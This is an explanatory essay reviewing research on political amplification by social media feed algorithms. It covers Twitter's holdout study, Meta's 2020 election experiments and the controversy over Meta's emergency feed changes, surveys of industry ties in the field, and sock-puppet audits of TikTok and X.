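### Six countries out of seven

Relative to group size, every party reached more people in the ranked group than in the chronological group, and some reached more than three times as many. Huszár and colleagues also compared the main centre-left and centre-right parties in each country. The centre-right party gained significantly more in six of the seven countries. In Germany, the difference between the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats was not statistically significant.

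The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the Liberals' reach by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%. In the United Kingdom, Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%. A Canadian with the ranked feed was 2.67 times as likely to see a Conservative tweet on a given day as one with the chronological feed, but only 1.43 times as likely to see a Liberal one. Ranking therefore raised the Conservatives' reach relative to the Liberals' by 87% (2.67 / 1.43 = 1.87). In the United Kingdom, it raised the Conservatives' reach relative to Labour's by 30%.

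Prime ministers sit in parliament in both Britain and Canada, so the researchers checked whether a few famous accounts had produced the gaps. The results were similar when they removed the leading figures on both sides. Being in government did not explain the pattern either, because the Conservatives governed in Britain but were in opposition in Canada.

Far-left and far-right parties, such as Die Linke and Alternative for Germany, generally gained less extra reach from Twitter's ranking than moderate parties in the same country. This is good evidence that the ranking did not boost politicians at the extremes the most. It is weaker evidence about extreme content, because the team measured only tweets by elected members, whose supporters may well have written angrier ones.

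### Why the gap appears for parties but not for politicians

The researchers also scored individual politicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Ranking increased some politicians' reach by up to 400%, while others reached fewer people than they would have in date order. But the researchers found no statistically significant link between a politician's party and their score.

This need not contradict the party results, because reach counts people rather than views. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and the chronological-feed and ranked-feed groups are the same size.

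| | People reached, chronological feed | People reached, ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four politicians | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Party A's two politicians combined | 100 (the same people) | 300 (no overlap) | +200% |
| Party B's two politicians combined | 100 (the same people) | 150 (the same people) | +50% |

Every politician's audience grows by 50%. Party A's two politicians shared an audience under the chronological feed but have separate audiences under the ranked one, so the party's combined reach triples. Party B's politicians share an audience under both feeds, so its combined reach grows by only 50%. The sum of the politicians' individual audiences rises from 200 to 300 for each party. The ranking gave both parties equal extra exposure but spread Party A's over more people.

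Something like this could easily have happened on Twitter. People who follow one Conservative MP probably follow several, so the MPs share an audience in a chronological feed. The ranked feed also shows tweets that friends have liked, so each MP's tweets may reach a different set of strangers. Huszár and colleagues explain that the two calculations can disagree because audiences overlap, but they published no overlap figures for any party, so it is unclear how much of the gap this accounts for.

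There are other possible reasons. A party's score depends heavily on the members most people see, whereas the individual comparison gives an obscure backbencher the same weight as a party leader. The individual comparison may also have missed a real difference, because scores varied so much within each party that a moderate gap between parties would be hard to detect. Its non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the algorithm treated politicians of both parties equally.

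A party's reach also can't exceed 100% of users, so if half of a country's users already see at least one of its tweets each day in a chronological timeline, ranking can at most double its reach. A party with widely followed members might have a low amplification score for this reason alone.

The party figures are relevant to concerns about how many voters hear from each party, while the individual figures are relevant to a legislator's suspicion that the algorithm suppresses her tweets because of her party. The individual figures give that suspicion little support.

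### News results that changed with the labels

Legislators write only a small part of what people read about politics, so the team also studied links to US news. They found about 100 million tweets that linked to 6.2 million articles, and left out recipes, sport and other non-political content where they could. There is no official list of left-wing and right-wing outlets, so they classified them using ratings from two organisations, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media.

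Under the AllSides ratings, the algorithm amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones. The partisan left gained 12%, and the partisan right slightly more. Under the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left gained 10.5%, clearly less than most other categories. Neutral outlets also gained less than most, but the remaining categories differed little. The claim that ranking favours partisan news on both sides therefore depends on which ratings one uses.

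The two organisations mostly agree about the right, but Ad Fontes tends to rate outlets on the left as more neutral than AllSides does. AllSides puts Vox, BuzzFeed and CNN's opinion pieces in its leftmost category. Ad Fontes puts them one step closer to the centre, so the most widely seen outlets that both place furthest left are the Daily Beast, Slate and the Intercept. Results also varied among outlets in the same category. In AllSides' leftmost category, Vox gained 16% and BuzzFeed lost 2%. On the right, Fox News and the *New York Post* raised the results for their categories, and Breitbart lowered the result for its category.

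Under both sets of ratings, the partisan right has some advantage over the partisan left, which fits the results for politicians. But the advantage is small under AllSides, and I would not base a claim of political bias on the news results alone.

### What else is in the percentages

Part of a party's +50% score may reflect only how much people used Twitter, rather than the algorithm picking out that party's tweets for promotion. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 analysis by Bandy and Lazovich, which found that users in Twitter's chronological holdout saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. People with the ranked feed therefore saw about 60% more, so a party could gain reach among them even if its tweets took up a smaller share of the feed.

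People who stop using the app altogether have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms found users with chronological feeds less likely to keep coming back. Huszár's team divided reach by the number of accounts Twitter had assigned to each group, including those whose owners had left. If more people left the chronological group, every party's amplification score would rise. That rise would be a legitimate part of ranking's effect, but it has nothing to do with politics. Comparing two parties is therefore more informative than looking at either party's score, because extra use of the app should raise both.

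Huszár and colleagues give more attention to interference between the two groups, which prevents an unbiased estimate of the effects of ranking. They considered statistical corrections but rejected them because none would guarantee an accurate estimate on a network as interconnected as Twitter.

Twitter also kept changing the ranking, partly in response to the experiment. It tested its models' predictions on users with chronological feeds before deciding whether to launch some features. The results therefore reflect a mixture of the versions that Twitter ran in those months. According to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms adjust their ranking weights frequently, and Twitter updated its published weights soon after releasing them in 2023.

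None of this explains why the right gained more. Twitter said in its announcement that it had identified what was happening, but that the reasons would be much harder to establish. The researchers suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. For example, if Conservative MPs wrote tweets that drew more replies, an algorithm that promotes tweets with many replies would favour them even if it had no information about their party.

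Twitter argued that amplification is a problem only when preferential treatment comes from the algorithm's design rather than from how people interact with it. That distinction is hard to maintain, because engineers decide which interactions the algorithm rewards and by how much. Later work has looked for the cause of amplification in users' behaviour. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of feeds collected after the company's sale, links the advantage of right-leaning accounts more to agitating posts and attention from Elon Musk than to their politics.

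### Company authors and private data

Five of the six authors worked for Twitter during some or all of the research. The sixth, Moritz Hardt of the University of California, Berkeley, was a paid consultant. Huszár left the staff in July 2020 and stayed on as a paid part-time consultant. Three authors declared a financial interest in the company.

Huszár and colleagues describe their dealings with Twitter in unusual detail. Soon after conceiving the project in November 2019, they wrote down hypotheses about abusive content, polarisation and misinformation, but did not publish the document. In June 2020 they put political content first because better outside data existed for it. This explanation is plausible, though outsiders cannot compare the original list with what the team published. Twitter did not suppress the question of abuse, since Bandy and Lazovich later reported that the chronological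 group saw "marginally abusive" tweets at a rate about 8% higher than other users did. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the ranked feed used signals of quality as well as engagement, so the result does not show that engagement-based ranking reduces abuse.

Before submitting the paper, the researchers needed approval from Twitter's policy, investor relations, intellectual property and communications teams, and comments from two technical reviewers. The researchers nominated these reviewers, who were usually Twitter employees. Twitter could refuse permission to publish, but the researchers knew of no case in which it had. They say that none of the reviewers asked for changes. Earlier, the policy team had objected to studying only two countries, and several teams had questioned the reliability of AllSides. Both objections seem to have improved the work.

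It is hard to say which result Twitter would have preferred. An advantage for the right embarrassed a company that wanted to look neutral, but it also answered conservatives who accused Twitter of silencing them. The timing shows the company's control more clearly. The internal review began on 27 August 2020, about ten weeks before the US presidential election, and the findings became public in October 2021. Academic peer review took up much of that time, but for over a year nobody outside a small circle could have known to ask for the results.

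Twitter's legal and privacy staff reviewed the study instead of a university ethics board, on the ground that the holdout existed for business purposes. They decided that users did not need any further notice or chance to consent.

Twitter offered aggregate data to other researchers who requested it and accepted its developer terms. One file gave amplification scores for each party, recalculated many times with random subsets of politicians and days. Another gave the daily audience of each of the 150 largest news outlets in both groups. Outside researchers could use these files to redraw the main charts and check the averages. They could also resolve an inconsistency in the published article, which dates the news tweets from 1 April to 15 August in one place and from 1 March to 30 June in another.

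Outsiders could do little more with the files. They contained no scores for individual politicians, so outsiders could not recheck the finding that party made no difference at the individual level. They also omitted the parties' audience sizes, which readers would need to judge the ceiling effect. Someone using a third set of media ratings could compare single outlets but could not calculate a new category's combined reach, because adding up audiences double-counts anyone who saw two outlets. Without the original logs, outsiders also could not test the random assignment or look for errors in the code.

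Twitter later acknowledged that the totals had limited other researchers' ability to replicate the findings. It announced a partnership with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways of analysing data without seeing it. They planned to let outsiders repeat the study, first on artificial data and then on the real data, with technical protections for users' privacy. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* called the amplification study a perfect example of the research it hoped to make possible.

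### After the sale

The partnership was an initiative of Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team, which had also produced the amplification study and was unrelated to Facebook's parent company. Musk reportedly laid the team off within about a week of buying Twitter in October 2022, and Amnesty International USA (2022) condemned the reported layoffs on 9 November. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs, and CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, wrote that Musk had disbanded the team.

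*County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022), one of the team's last papers, appeared the same month. It examined whether tweets from US counties with different racial compositions got different numbers of views. The team used counties because Twitter did not normally record users' race.

The journal article lists Twitter email addresses for Huszár and Luca Belli as the contacts for requesting the amplification data, but neither man still works at Twitter. Belli founded a consultancy and has advised the European Commission on the rules for researchers' access to platform data, according to *Luca Belli*, a short Tech Policy Press profile.

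The feed also changed quickly. In January 2023, Twitter began pushing users towards its recommended "For You" tab, then reversed course within two weeks (Fortune, 2023). The following month, after Musk threatened to fire engineers, they built a system that promoted his tweets to the entire user base, according to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*.

Twitter does not seem to have said publicly whether it kept the control group's 11.6 million accounts on a chronological feed, moved them to the ranked one or stopped tracking them. The code it released in 2023 shows that it still had an internal system for running experiments. CSMaP noted that the company was feeding that system measurements of Musk's personal experience of Twitter.

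## Meta's joint experiments with academics in the 2020 US election

Twitter's employees designed, ran and wrote up the holdout study largely by themselves. For the 2020 presidential election, Facebook tried sharing the work with outside academics, who would choose the questions and write the papers while the company ran the experiments on its own systems. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, calls the resulting US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study the most ambitious social science of social media to date.

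Researchers at Facebook, whose parent company became Meta in 2021, started the project early in 2020. They approached Talia Stroud, a communication professor at the University of Texas at Austin, and Joshua Tucker, a politics professor at New York University. The founders of Social Science One, the body behind Facebook's earlier data-sharing scheme, had recommended both, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker recruited 15 more academics, and the first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

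### Who controlled what

The academics proposed the questions and the designs. According to the team's own announcement, CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. An academic led each paper and made the final decisions about its analysis and text. Meta had agreed in advance that it could not block a paper because of its findings.

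Meta recruited the participants by placing survey invitations at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, handled the surveys, and its ethics board approved the experiments. Meta's engineers altered the feeds, collected the logs and wrote the code that turned the logs into data the academics could analyse. The academics reviewed the code but never held the raw data on individual users, and they received only totals when they studied the whole US user base.

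Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection. The academics took no money from Meta for the project and found grants elsewhere for research assistants and time off teaching. But six of them, including Stroud and Tucker, list other research funding from Meta in the disclosures published with Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), one of the project's later papers. Stroud also lists paid consulting for the company.

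The team preregistered its experiments by filing public plans before the data were available. The plan for one experiment named the main outcomes, subgroups and statistical tests, and included empty versions of the key tables. Preregistration makes it hard to measure many outcomes and report only the favorable ones. Readers can compare these plans with the published papers, which they could not do with the hypotheses Twitter's team wrote privately in 2019. The team also placed de-identified data in an archive at the University of Michigan. Researchers with their university's ethics approval can apply to use the data to check the results or study elections.

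### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's official observer. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, read emails and drafts, and interviewed Meta employees and academics. In *Science* he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but argued that the project should not be a model for future work because Meta had granted its independence, an arrangement he called "independence by permission".

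Wagner explained this verdict in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He thinks that independent research should not rely wholly on the company for money and that researchers should hold the raw data. The project met neither condition. Some academics had also wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta would not allow this. The team could switch ranking off or show users less of a type of content, but presumably could not have tested a ranking formula designed to calm people.

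More troubling, Wagner suggests that the academics may have missed things they did not know to ask about. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Wagner saw one such incident. The leaders of one paper asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, an academic said it would have been nice to have such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have provided some. Wagner does not know whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. On questions of method, he found Meta's staff open and eager to help.

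Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the most likely to get into a leading journal, so most academics would have made the same choice. But this order meant that the first headlines about the 17-paper project would come from the papers that Meta's staff expected to show the smallest effects.

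Meta describes the academics as having had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner's account supports a narrower claim, that the academics decided what to write and chose among the experiments Meta was willing to run. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), which introduces a commentary that Tucker co-wrote, notes that platforms rarely agree to collaborate on such experiments at all.

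### Three altered feeds

The three main experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, with surveys before and after the election on 3 November. In each, the team randomly assigned people to an altered feed or the normal one and analysed roughly 23,000 Facebook users. The chronological experiment also covered about 21,000 people on Instagram. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw Meta's invitation and 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed to take part.

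In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one for some participants, which reduced their time on Facebook by about a fifth. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79).

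The chronological feed also changed what users saw. On Facebook, political content's share of the feed was 15.2% higher than under ranking. The share from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from 2.6% to about 4.4%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. So by the usual definition of amplification, Facebook's ranking at the time amplified incivility and reduced the share of untrustworthy content.

A second experiment removed reshared posts. Political news fell by more than half as a share of the feed, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. People also knew less about recent news as a result. Andrew Guess, one of the academics who led the experiment, said that reshares contain more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing them reduces both.

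The third experiment tested the idea that Facebook traps people in echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used a Facebook model that predicts each user's politics, then lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups on the user's own side. They included nonpolitical posts, such as holiday photographs, because political content made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw.

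On an average day, a person in the control group saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources. In the treatment group, it was 92 out of 255. Posts from the other side filled only part of the gap, rising from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. Participants were also more likely to click on or respond to the like-minded posts that still got through. (For two days around the election, a technical fault let more like-minded posts back in, which was unfortunate timing but a small part of a three-month study.)

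None of the three experiments detected an effect on political polarisation. The researchers measured issue polarisation (how far apart the two parties' supporters are on policy) and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). Nyhan and colleagues estimated effects on eight main attitude measures, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. They also made 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as conservatives or people with low digital literacy, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

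These null results are informative, because the samples were large enough to detect quite small changes in opinion.

### Leaving the platform, and hiding its political advertisements

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of using the platforms at all, which is broader than the effect of ranking. They paid people to deactivate their accounts, and analysed 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. About a quarter got $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest got $25 to stay away for one week.

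People who left either platform participated less in politics, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout did not change detectably. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news but may have been slightly better at spotting false stories. Their net support for Donald Trump also fell slightly, though the drop just missed the significance threshold the team had set in advance. Effects on polarisation were close to zero.

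The advertising experiment removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the same six weeks. It involved 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements went to a party's own supporters and many asked for donations, so the experiment removed fewer attempts at persuasion than its name might suggest.

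### The 63 emergency changes

While the experiments were running, Meta was changing the ranked feed for everyone. It had prepared emergency measures for the election, which it internally called "break-glass" measures, and some of them made untrustworthy news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 such changes to the feed during the chronological experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper.

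The ranked feed was the control condition, so if Meta reduced misinformation in that feed for the election, the chronological feed would look worse by comparison than it would have a year earlier. A reader could then wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation as much as the paper reported.

Bagchi and colleagues checked this with the dataset of shared links that Facebook had released through Social Science One. They sorted news outlets by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores outlets for accuracy, and tracked how often US users viewed each kind. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year they studied. NewsGuard's ratings gave similar results.

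Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. (This is equivalent to the 68.8% rise from the ranked feed to the chronological one, since 1 ÷ 1.688 is about 0.59.) Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of this gap, but they don't calculate how much. For a rough estimate, let the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed be 100, which makes the ranked feed's 59.1. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would otherwise have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76 = 77.8. The normal gap would then be about 22%, roughly half the reported 40.9%.

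The answer depends heavily on what one assumes about the changes:

| Assumed effect of the emergency changes on the ranked feed | Ranked feed without them (chronological = 100) | Normal gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 41% |
| 24% cut, from 3 November only | 68.3 | 32% |
| 24% cut, throughout | 77.8 | 22% |
| 41% cut, throughout | 100 | None |

The second row is based on calendar dates. The experiment lasted 91 days, and only 51 of them fell on or after 3 November. But some measures probably took effect earlier. David Lazer, one of the project's academics, told Northeastern University that misinformation sharing was unlikely to have plummeted on its own right before the election.

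The 24% figure may also misstate the effect of Meta's measures, which coincided with the end of the campaign and a surge in claims about voter fraud. If false claims would otherwise have spread more widely than usual, the measures prevented that rise as well as producing the fall, so their true effect was larger than 24%. But some of the fall may have occurred because people turned to mainstream outlets to follow the count, which would make the true effect smaller.

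The two teams also measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues looked at links to news sites that users had shared at least 100 times, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with two or more reports for misinformation. In addition, deleting a false post, or making it harder to reshare, would have kept it out of both the chronological and the algorithmic feed. To the extent that the emergency measures worked this way, they would have changed the gap between the feeds less than the table implies.

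I would not put much weight on any single row, but the direction of the original finding holds in every row except the last, which requires the measures to have been much more powerful than the 24% fall suggests. Even in normal times, the ranked feed probably contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, though nobody outside Meta can say how much less.

Later work from the project supports the view that the measures mattered. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) traced about a billion posts that Americans reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. The spread of misinformation fell sharply in the periods when Meta moderated most aggressively. Lazer said that Facebook had changed so many things at once that nobody could tell which had worked. An earlier study cited in the paper found that one of the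 measures, boosting credible news sources, had minimal effects.

The academics who worked on that paper asked Meta for more details of the emergency measures and did not get them. Meta employees co-authored the paper, as they did the one by Guess and colleagues, which had 12 co-authors from Meta according to University College Dublin. The academics had the right to publish whatever they found, but they could not find out exactly what their control group had seen.

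Guess and colleagues can defend their 2023 paper by pointing to its caveat that the results might have been different with another ranking system. They compared the chronological feed with the ranked feed Facebook was running, and the difference they measured was real. Bagchi and colleagues answer that the caveat implies a single, fixed ranking system, when the system changed partway through the experiment. I think the critics are right, because readers of the 2023 paper had no way to know that the ranking had already changed.

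*Science* published the critics' letter in September 2024 together with an editorial, "Context matters in social media". The editors accepted that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. They did not retract the paper.

The dispute affects the other two feed experiments less. In each, both the treatment and control groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency changes presumably reached both and the comparison stayed fair. But both feeds contained less untrustworthy news than usual. Nyhan and colleagues write that their control group's feed "was not systematically altered". This is true of the researchers' own intervention, but Meta had changed the feed.

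Preregistration could not have prevented any of this, because it committed the academics to a plan but Meta had no obligation to announce changes to its algorithm. A public register of such changes would address that gap. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company that knows it is being studied could change its feed to make itself look better. They do not accuse Meta of doing so, and many people expected the election to end in violence, which is enough to explain the timing of the changes.

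### What the null results can support

The experiments are strong evidence that switching an individual American adult to a chronological Facebook feed in the autumn of 2020 would probably not have made that person noticeably less partisan by Christmas. The popular proposal to force companies to offer such feeds therefore needs a justification other than a quick reduction in polarisation.

The experiments are much weaker evidence that ranking has no effect on politics. When the first papers came out, Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already been around for years, or that people get their information from many other places. Someone who had joined Facebook in 2008 had been using ranked feeds for twelve years when the experiment began. Nyhan and colleagues looked for larger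 effects among people who had joined more recently and found none, which counts a little against the second explanation, though few American adults in 2020 were new to social media.

Wagner thinks an election is probably when researchers are least likely to see polarisation fall, because television, friends and the campaigns all push it up. Allcott and colleagues offer this as one reason their results differ from those of an earlier deactivation experiment. In that experiment, run before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on issues by 0.10 standard deviations, whereas the corresponding effect in 2020 was close to zero.

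Participants used Facebook far more than average, and those in the echo-chamber experiment leaned Democratic and were relatively well educated. The researchers weighted their results to match Facebook's users, which corrects for differences they could measure but not for those they couldn't. For example, people who agree to let academics watch their feeds may be harder to persuade than those who ignore the invitation. Selection was more severe in the deactivation experiment, where Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users and ended up with fewer than 20,000 participants.

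The experiments also changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of users, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues' power-grid objection applies to them. Larger samples would not solve this problem, because even a million scattered participants would still be surrounded by people with ranked feeds.

All three experiments took away something that might polarise people, partly because the researchers thought it would be unethical to add more of it. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that adding like-minded content might do more harm than removing it does good. In a later experiment on X, turning the ranked feed on shifted some political views, but turning it off did not shift them back, which offers some support for this asymmetry.

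Whether an effect is close to zero depends on what it is compared with. Allcott and colleagues estimate that leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to a reduction of 0.062. They also cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with five extra weeks away from Facebook producing a reduction equal to about three years of that growth, which few people would call negligible.

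### How Meta and the press presented the results

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, he also wrote that there was little evidence of meaningful effects on political attitudes, beliefs or behaviour.

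The word "alone" makes the first claim almost impossible to dispute. Wagner said he knew of no serious researcher who thought social media was the only cause of polarisation. The second claim is more substantial, but it goes further than experiments covering a few months of one election can support. Wagner, some of the project's academics and officials at *Science* all objected to Clegg's account. Meta wanted to publish his account before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested.

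*Science* put the words "Wired to Split" on its package of papers. Meta asked for a question mark, but the journal refused and said its presentation was fair, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Meta had a point, because the two experiments in the package gave no sign that the design of Meta's platforms was dividing users. Another paper in the package did find that liberals and conservatives on Facebook saw very different political news, and that conservatives made up most of the audience for 97% of the political links that fact-checkers had rated false.

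Much of the press ran headlines suggesting that Facebook might not have ruined politics after all. Some of the academics' own titles also claimed more than the experiments had tested. "Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing" makes a general claim about how these sources affect people, but the experiment tested only what happens when people see a third fewer of them for three months.

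### Industry ties across the field

The election project was unusually open about Meta's role. Other research often is not, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and four companies: Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. A link meant that an author had worked for one of the companies, taken its money or published with its employees within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules, which ranges from three to five years.

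By this standard, 49% of the articles had a tie to industry, but readers could have learned of one from only 20% of all the articles. The difference of 29 percentage points gave the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) its headline. Among articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

A small group of researchers accounted for most of the ties. Only 21% of authors had any, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration. Researchers who wrote six or more of these articles almost always had ties. These prolific researchers also referee and edit their colleagues' work, and academic editors with ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor. None of the published articles disclosed this.

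These figures do not show that anyone's results were wrong. The definition of a tie is broad enough that a researcher with a Google grant has one when writing about Facebook. An academic who published with Meta's staff in the election study would count as having a tie in every paper for the next few years, including one critical of Meta. One would also expect the most successful researchers to have close contact with companies in a field where companies own the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether articles with ties reach conclusions more favorable to the companies.

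In the 2026 data, industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, much of which tests how individuals respond to false headlines, and scarce in research on how platforms and networks behave as systems. This pattern fits the concern raised in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) that technology companies can shape what scientists learn about their products because they hold both the data and much of the money. A company can do this without falsifying anything, by funding researchers who were already interested in users' mistakes and not those who study its algorithms. The data cannot distinguish this kind of influence from researchers choosing their topics first and finding funders later.

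Outsiders cannot fully check the 2026 study either. The team described its statistical methods in detail but withheld the dataset because it would identify individual researchers. The team searched only public records, which miss gifts, shares and most consulting, so it regards its count as a minimum. Those records showed only 14% of the years of company funding listed on the editors' CVs that the team checked. The team declares some ties of its own, including Jevin West's role on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, from which he says he received no money. Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit all their published social media research and correct articles that broke the disclosure rules.

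## Outside audits that observe feeds

Researchers run outside audits without the company's cooperation. Nobody at the company approves their questions, so these audits avoid the "independence by permission" that troubled Wagner. But the researchers have to find their own way to estimate what people would have seen without the algorithm.

### How an artificial-account audit works

Researchers can create two artificial accounts, often called sock puppets, that differ only in which party's videos they have watched, whereas two real people differ in many ways. In the basic design described in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024), researchers give each account a history from which the algorithm can learn the account's tastes, record the recommendations, and test whether accounts with different histories get different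 ones.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) carried out a large audit of this kind on TikTok, which they report in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. They proceeded as follows:

1. Each week from 30 April to 4 November 2024, they opened 21 new accounts.
2. They placed each account in New York, Texas or Georgia by routing its connection through that state and faking the phone's location.
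3. On the first day, Republican accounts watched up to 400 videos that favoured their party or attacked the other one, and Democratic accounts did the reverse. A neutral group in Georgia skipped this stage.
4. For the next six days, each account watched TikTok's "For You" feed, ten videos at a time, with hour-long breaks to avoid looking like a bot.
5. Three language models read the transcripts of the recommended videos and voted on whether each was political and which side it took.
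6. The team compared what the Republican and Democratic accounts had received.

The accounts received about 284,000 recommendations. Only 23% of the distinct videos had transcripts, but a check on videos without them suggested a similar partisan mix.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, and most of this difference came from videos attacking the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that Democratic accounts received, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those that Republican accounts received. For videos praising the other party, the figures were 2.9% and 2.3%. Opposing content therefore totaled 17.1% for Democratic accounts and 8.1% for Republican accounts. Since the first total is more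 than double the second, the 7.5% seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase.

The skew could have arisen because Republican videos were more popular. To test this, the team built 48 models of a feed that recommends videos purely by visible measures such as likes, comments and follower counts. The real skew was substantially larger than these models predicted. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), also reports that, to explain the skew, a hidden measure of engagement would have to differ between the parties' videos by 98 times as much as likes did. If the videos differed little in likes, however, 98 times that difference might not be very large. TikTok also reportedly predicts how long people will watch a video, which outsiders cannot see.

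The 2025 version described a "significant Republican bias in TikTok's recommendation algorithm". The 2026 version reports a skew and says the data cannot show whether it came from the algorithm's rules, the supply of videos or something else. The later wording fits the evidence better because the audit had no chronological baseline. It can show that the app treated mirror-image accounts differently, but not that either party got more reach than it would have had without ranking.

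### A baseline for posts from strangers

By late 2024, posts recommended from strangers made up about half of a typical "For You" feed on X. The chronological feed contains none of these posts, so it cannot serve as a baseline for them. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) instead used accounts with politically balanced tastes as the baseline.

The researchers opened 120 accounts on X in four groups of 30. The left-leaning accounts followed ten news outlets, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and the Democrats' House and Senate accounts. The right-leaning accounts followed the Republican equivalents, the balanced accounts followed moderate outlets and candidates from both sides, and the neutral accounts followed nobody. From 2 October to 19 November 2024, a program collected each account's feed four times a day and gathered 9.79 million tweets in total.

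The researchers counted how often each author appeared per 1,000 tweets, giving more weight to tweets near the top of the feed. For the left-leaning group, the measure was then:

amplification = (exposure in left-leaning accounts + 1) ÷ (exposure in balanced accounts + 1) − 1

If an author scores 3 among left-leaning accounts and 1 among balanced ones, amplification is (3 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) − 1 = +100%. Adding 1 to each score avoids dividing by zero when the balanced accounts never see an author, but it also shrinks the result, which would otherwise be +200%, so these percentages are not comparable with the ones Twitter published.

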